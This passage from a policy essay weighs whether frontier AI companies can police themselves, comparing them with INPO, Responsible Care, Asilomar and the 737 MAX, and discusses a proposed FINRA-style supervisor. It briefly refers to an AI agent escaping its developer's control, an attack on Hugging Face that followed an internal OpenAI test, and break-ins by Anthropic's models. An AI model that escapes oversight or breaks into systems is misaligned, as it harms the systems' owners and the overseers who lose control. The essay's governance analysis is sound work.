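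AI regulators would start with even less expertise than the FAA had. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, learns about an escaped agent mainly from the company that lost control of it.

### Do frontier AI companies meet the conditions?

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| Case | Members | Could others see a breach? | What a violator could lose | Result |
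|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | About 160 firms by 1996 | Emissions, through federal data | Membership, in theory | Probably fewer accidents, but no less pollution |
| INPO | 26 utilities in 2010 | Inspectors could; the public could not | Standing among peers, insurance, the right to operate | Much safer plants, partly thanks to INPO |
| Asilomar | A small group of laboratories | Usually, on publication | Standing, perhaps grants | Held for seven months |
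| 737 MAX | One manufacturer | The FAA, if Boeing told it | Approval of the aircraft | Two crashes and 346 deaths |
| Frontier AI | Six companies in the White House accord | Only partly, through invited evaluators | Mainly reputation; fines under some laws | Mixed |

**Few members.** AI meets this condition better than the nuclear industry did, since the accord has only six members. But DeepSeek, Mistral and other developers have not agreed to its terms.

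Inspectors can observe how a reactor is run by walking through it, and most American reactors use one of a few familiar designs. The oil spill commission doubted that INPO's methods would transfer fully to drilling, because the technology kept changing and companies guarded it from rivals. AI is more like drilling in both respects. INPO could also borrow inspectors from other utilities because most of them did not compete for the same customers. AI companies do compete, so an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn secrets worth billions of dollars to OpenAI.

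Outsiders also lack good public data on AI incidents. Researchers could show that Responsible Care wasn't reducing pollution because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. No such inventory exists for AI incidents, and California and New York will publish only anonymised totals. Without figures for each company, nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study for AI developers.

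**Peer sanctions.** AI companies could copy INPO's closed meeting at little expense. An evaluator such as METR could grade each developer's internal safety and read the grades to all the chief executives together, provided it left out anything that would cause antitrust problems. INPO's experience suggests this would have some effect. But a poor grade would have no further consequences for an AI company, because no insurer requires it to belong to a safety body and no regulator would be ready to step in.

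The chemical and utility industries faced different threats of regulation. Chemical companies feared that Congress might pass new laws, which was enough to make them set up a programme but not to make members cut pollution. Utilities faced an agency that could already close a plant. Nash notes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts, which fits AI well. But companies that write a code to calm the public have no need to make it stricter than that requires.

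American AI companies mostly face the threat of new legislation, which Congress may pass in 2027 and Trump may veto. The European Commission can already restrict a model's sale, but it has no arrangement like the NRC's for reading what private evaluators find inside a laboratory.

### Do AI companies share a fate?

Advocates of self-policing rely most on the remaining condition, a shared reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that a whole industry often suffers when one firm fails. If one company's AI system caused a catastrophe, legislators would probably impose strict rules on every developer, and customers might abandon the technology. Each developer would therefore have a selfish reason to make its rivals careful. The nuclear industry's experience makes this plausible. According to Ellis's slides, American utilities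 ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97, though high costs had begun to stop orders before Three Mile Island.

So far, AI companies have shared only some of the consequences of one another's accidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission both questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its own models. California sued only OpenAI. Customers can distinguish the leading AI developers much better than the public could distinguish chemical companies, and Anthropic markets itself partly as safer than the others. This gives each company a reason to be careful itself, but less reason to help a rival avoid an embarrassing accident.

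The more serious objection is that a decisive lead could be worth more to a company than the industry's shared reputation. Suppose rushing a model would raise the chance of an industry-wide disaster by 5 percentage points, and a disaster would cost the company $1 trillion. If rushing also raised the company's chance of a lead worth $10 trillion by 1 percentage point, the expected gain would be $100 billion and the expected loss $50 billion, so a company that cared only about money would rush. These figures are invented, but the problem is real for any company that believes the winner will take most of the market.

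Nuclear utilities never faced this temptation. A utility could not take over the country's electricity supply by running its reactor carelessly, and at the time most had a local monopoly with prices set by the state. Rees counted this lack of competition among the reasons for INPO's success. The head of the NRC told INPO's members in 1996 that deregulation and competition were testing both organisations (NRC (1996)). Competition in AI is far fiercer than the competition she was describing.

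No AI company has yet gained a lead of more than a few months, which favours self-regulation. As in the repeated game, a company that expects another close race next year should value its reputation more highly. But the shared-fate argument is weak for a company that expects a turning point soon.

### Self-regulation with a supervisor

One proposal would give the AI industry something closer to the NRC. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) had made a similar proposal in April.

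Under Google's version, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Three days after Hassabis published his article, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The accord the companies signed in September has no such supervisor.

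Critics expect the body to be lenient. Fortune (2026) quotes Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner, who says "self-regulation is not viable" because of conflicts of interest, and the analyst Carmi Levy, who calls the plan a "self-serving roadmap". Their objection is strong against a voluntary body but weaker against one that companies must join by law and that a government agency can overrule, because such a body would have the sanctions Responsible Care lacked.

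The design of a self-regulation scheme would matter a great deal. From 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed" in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market. In the oil industry, the oil spill commission insisted that a self-policing body must be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but the industry set up its new safety centre inside the institute.

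Google's proposal also focuses on models that are about to go on sale, so it would not have covered the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. INPO inspects how utilities run their plants day to day, and an AI body doing the same would have had reason to inspect OpenAI's test environment before July.
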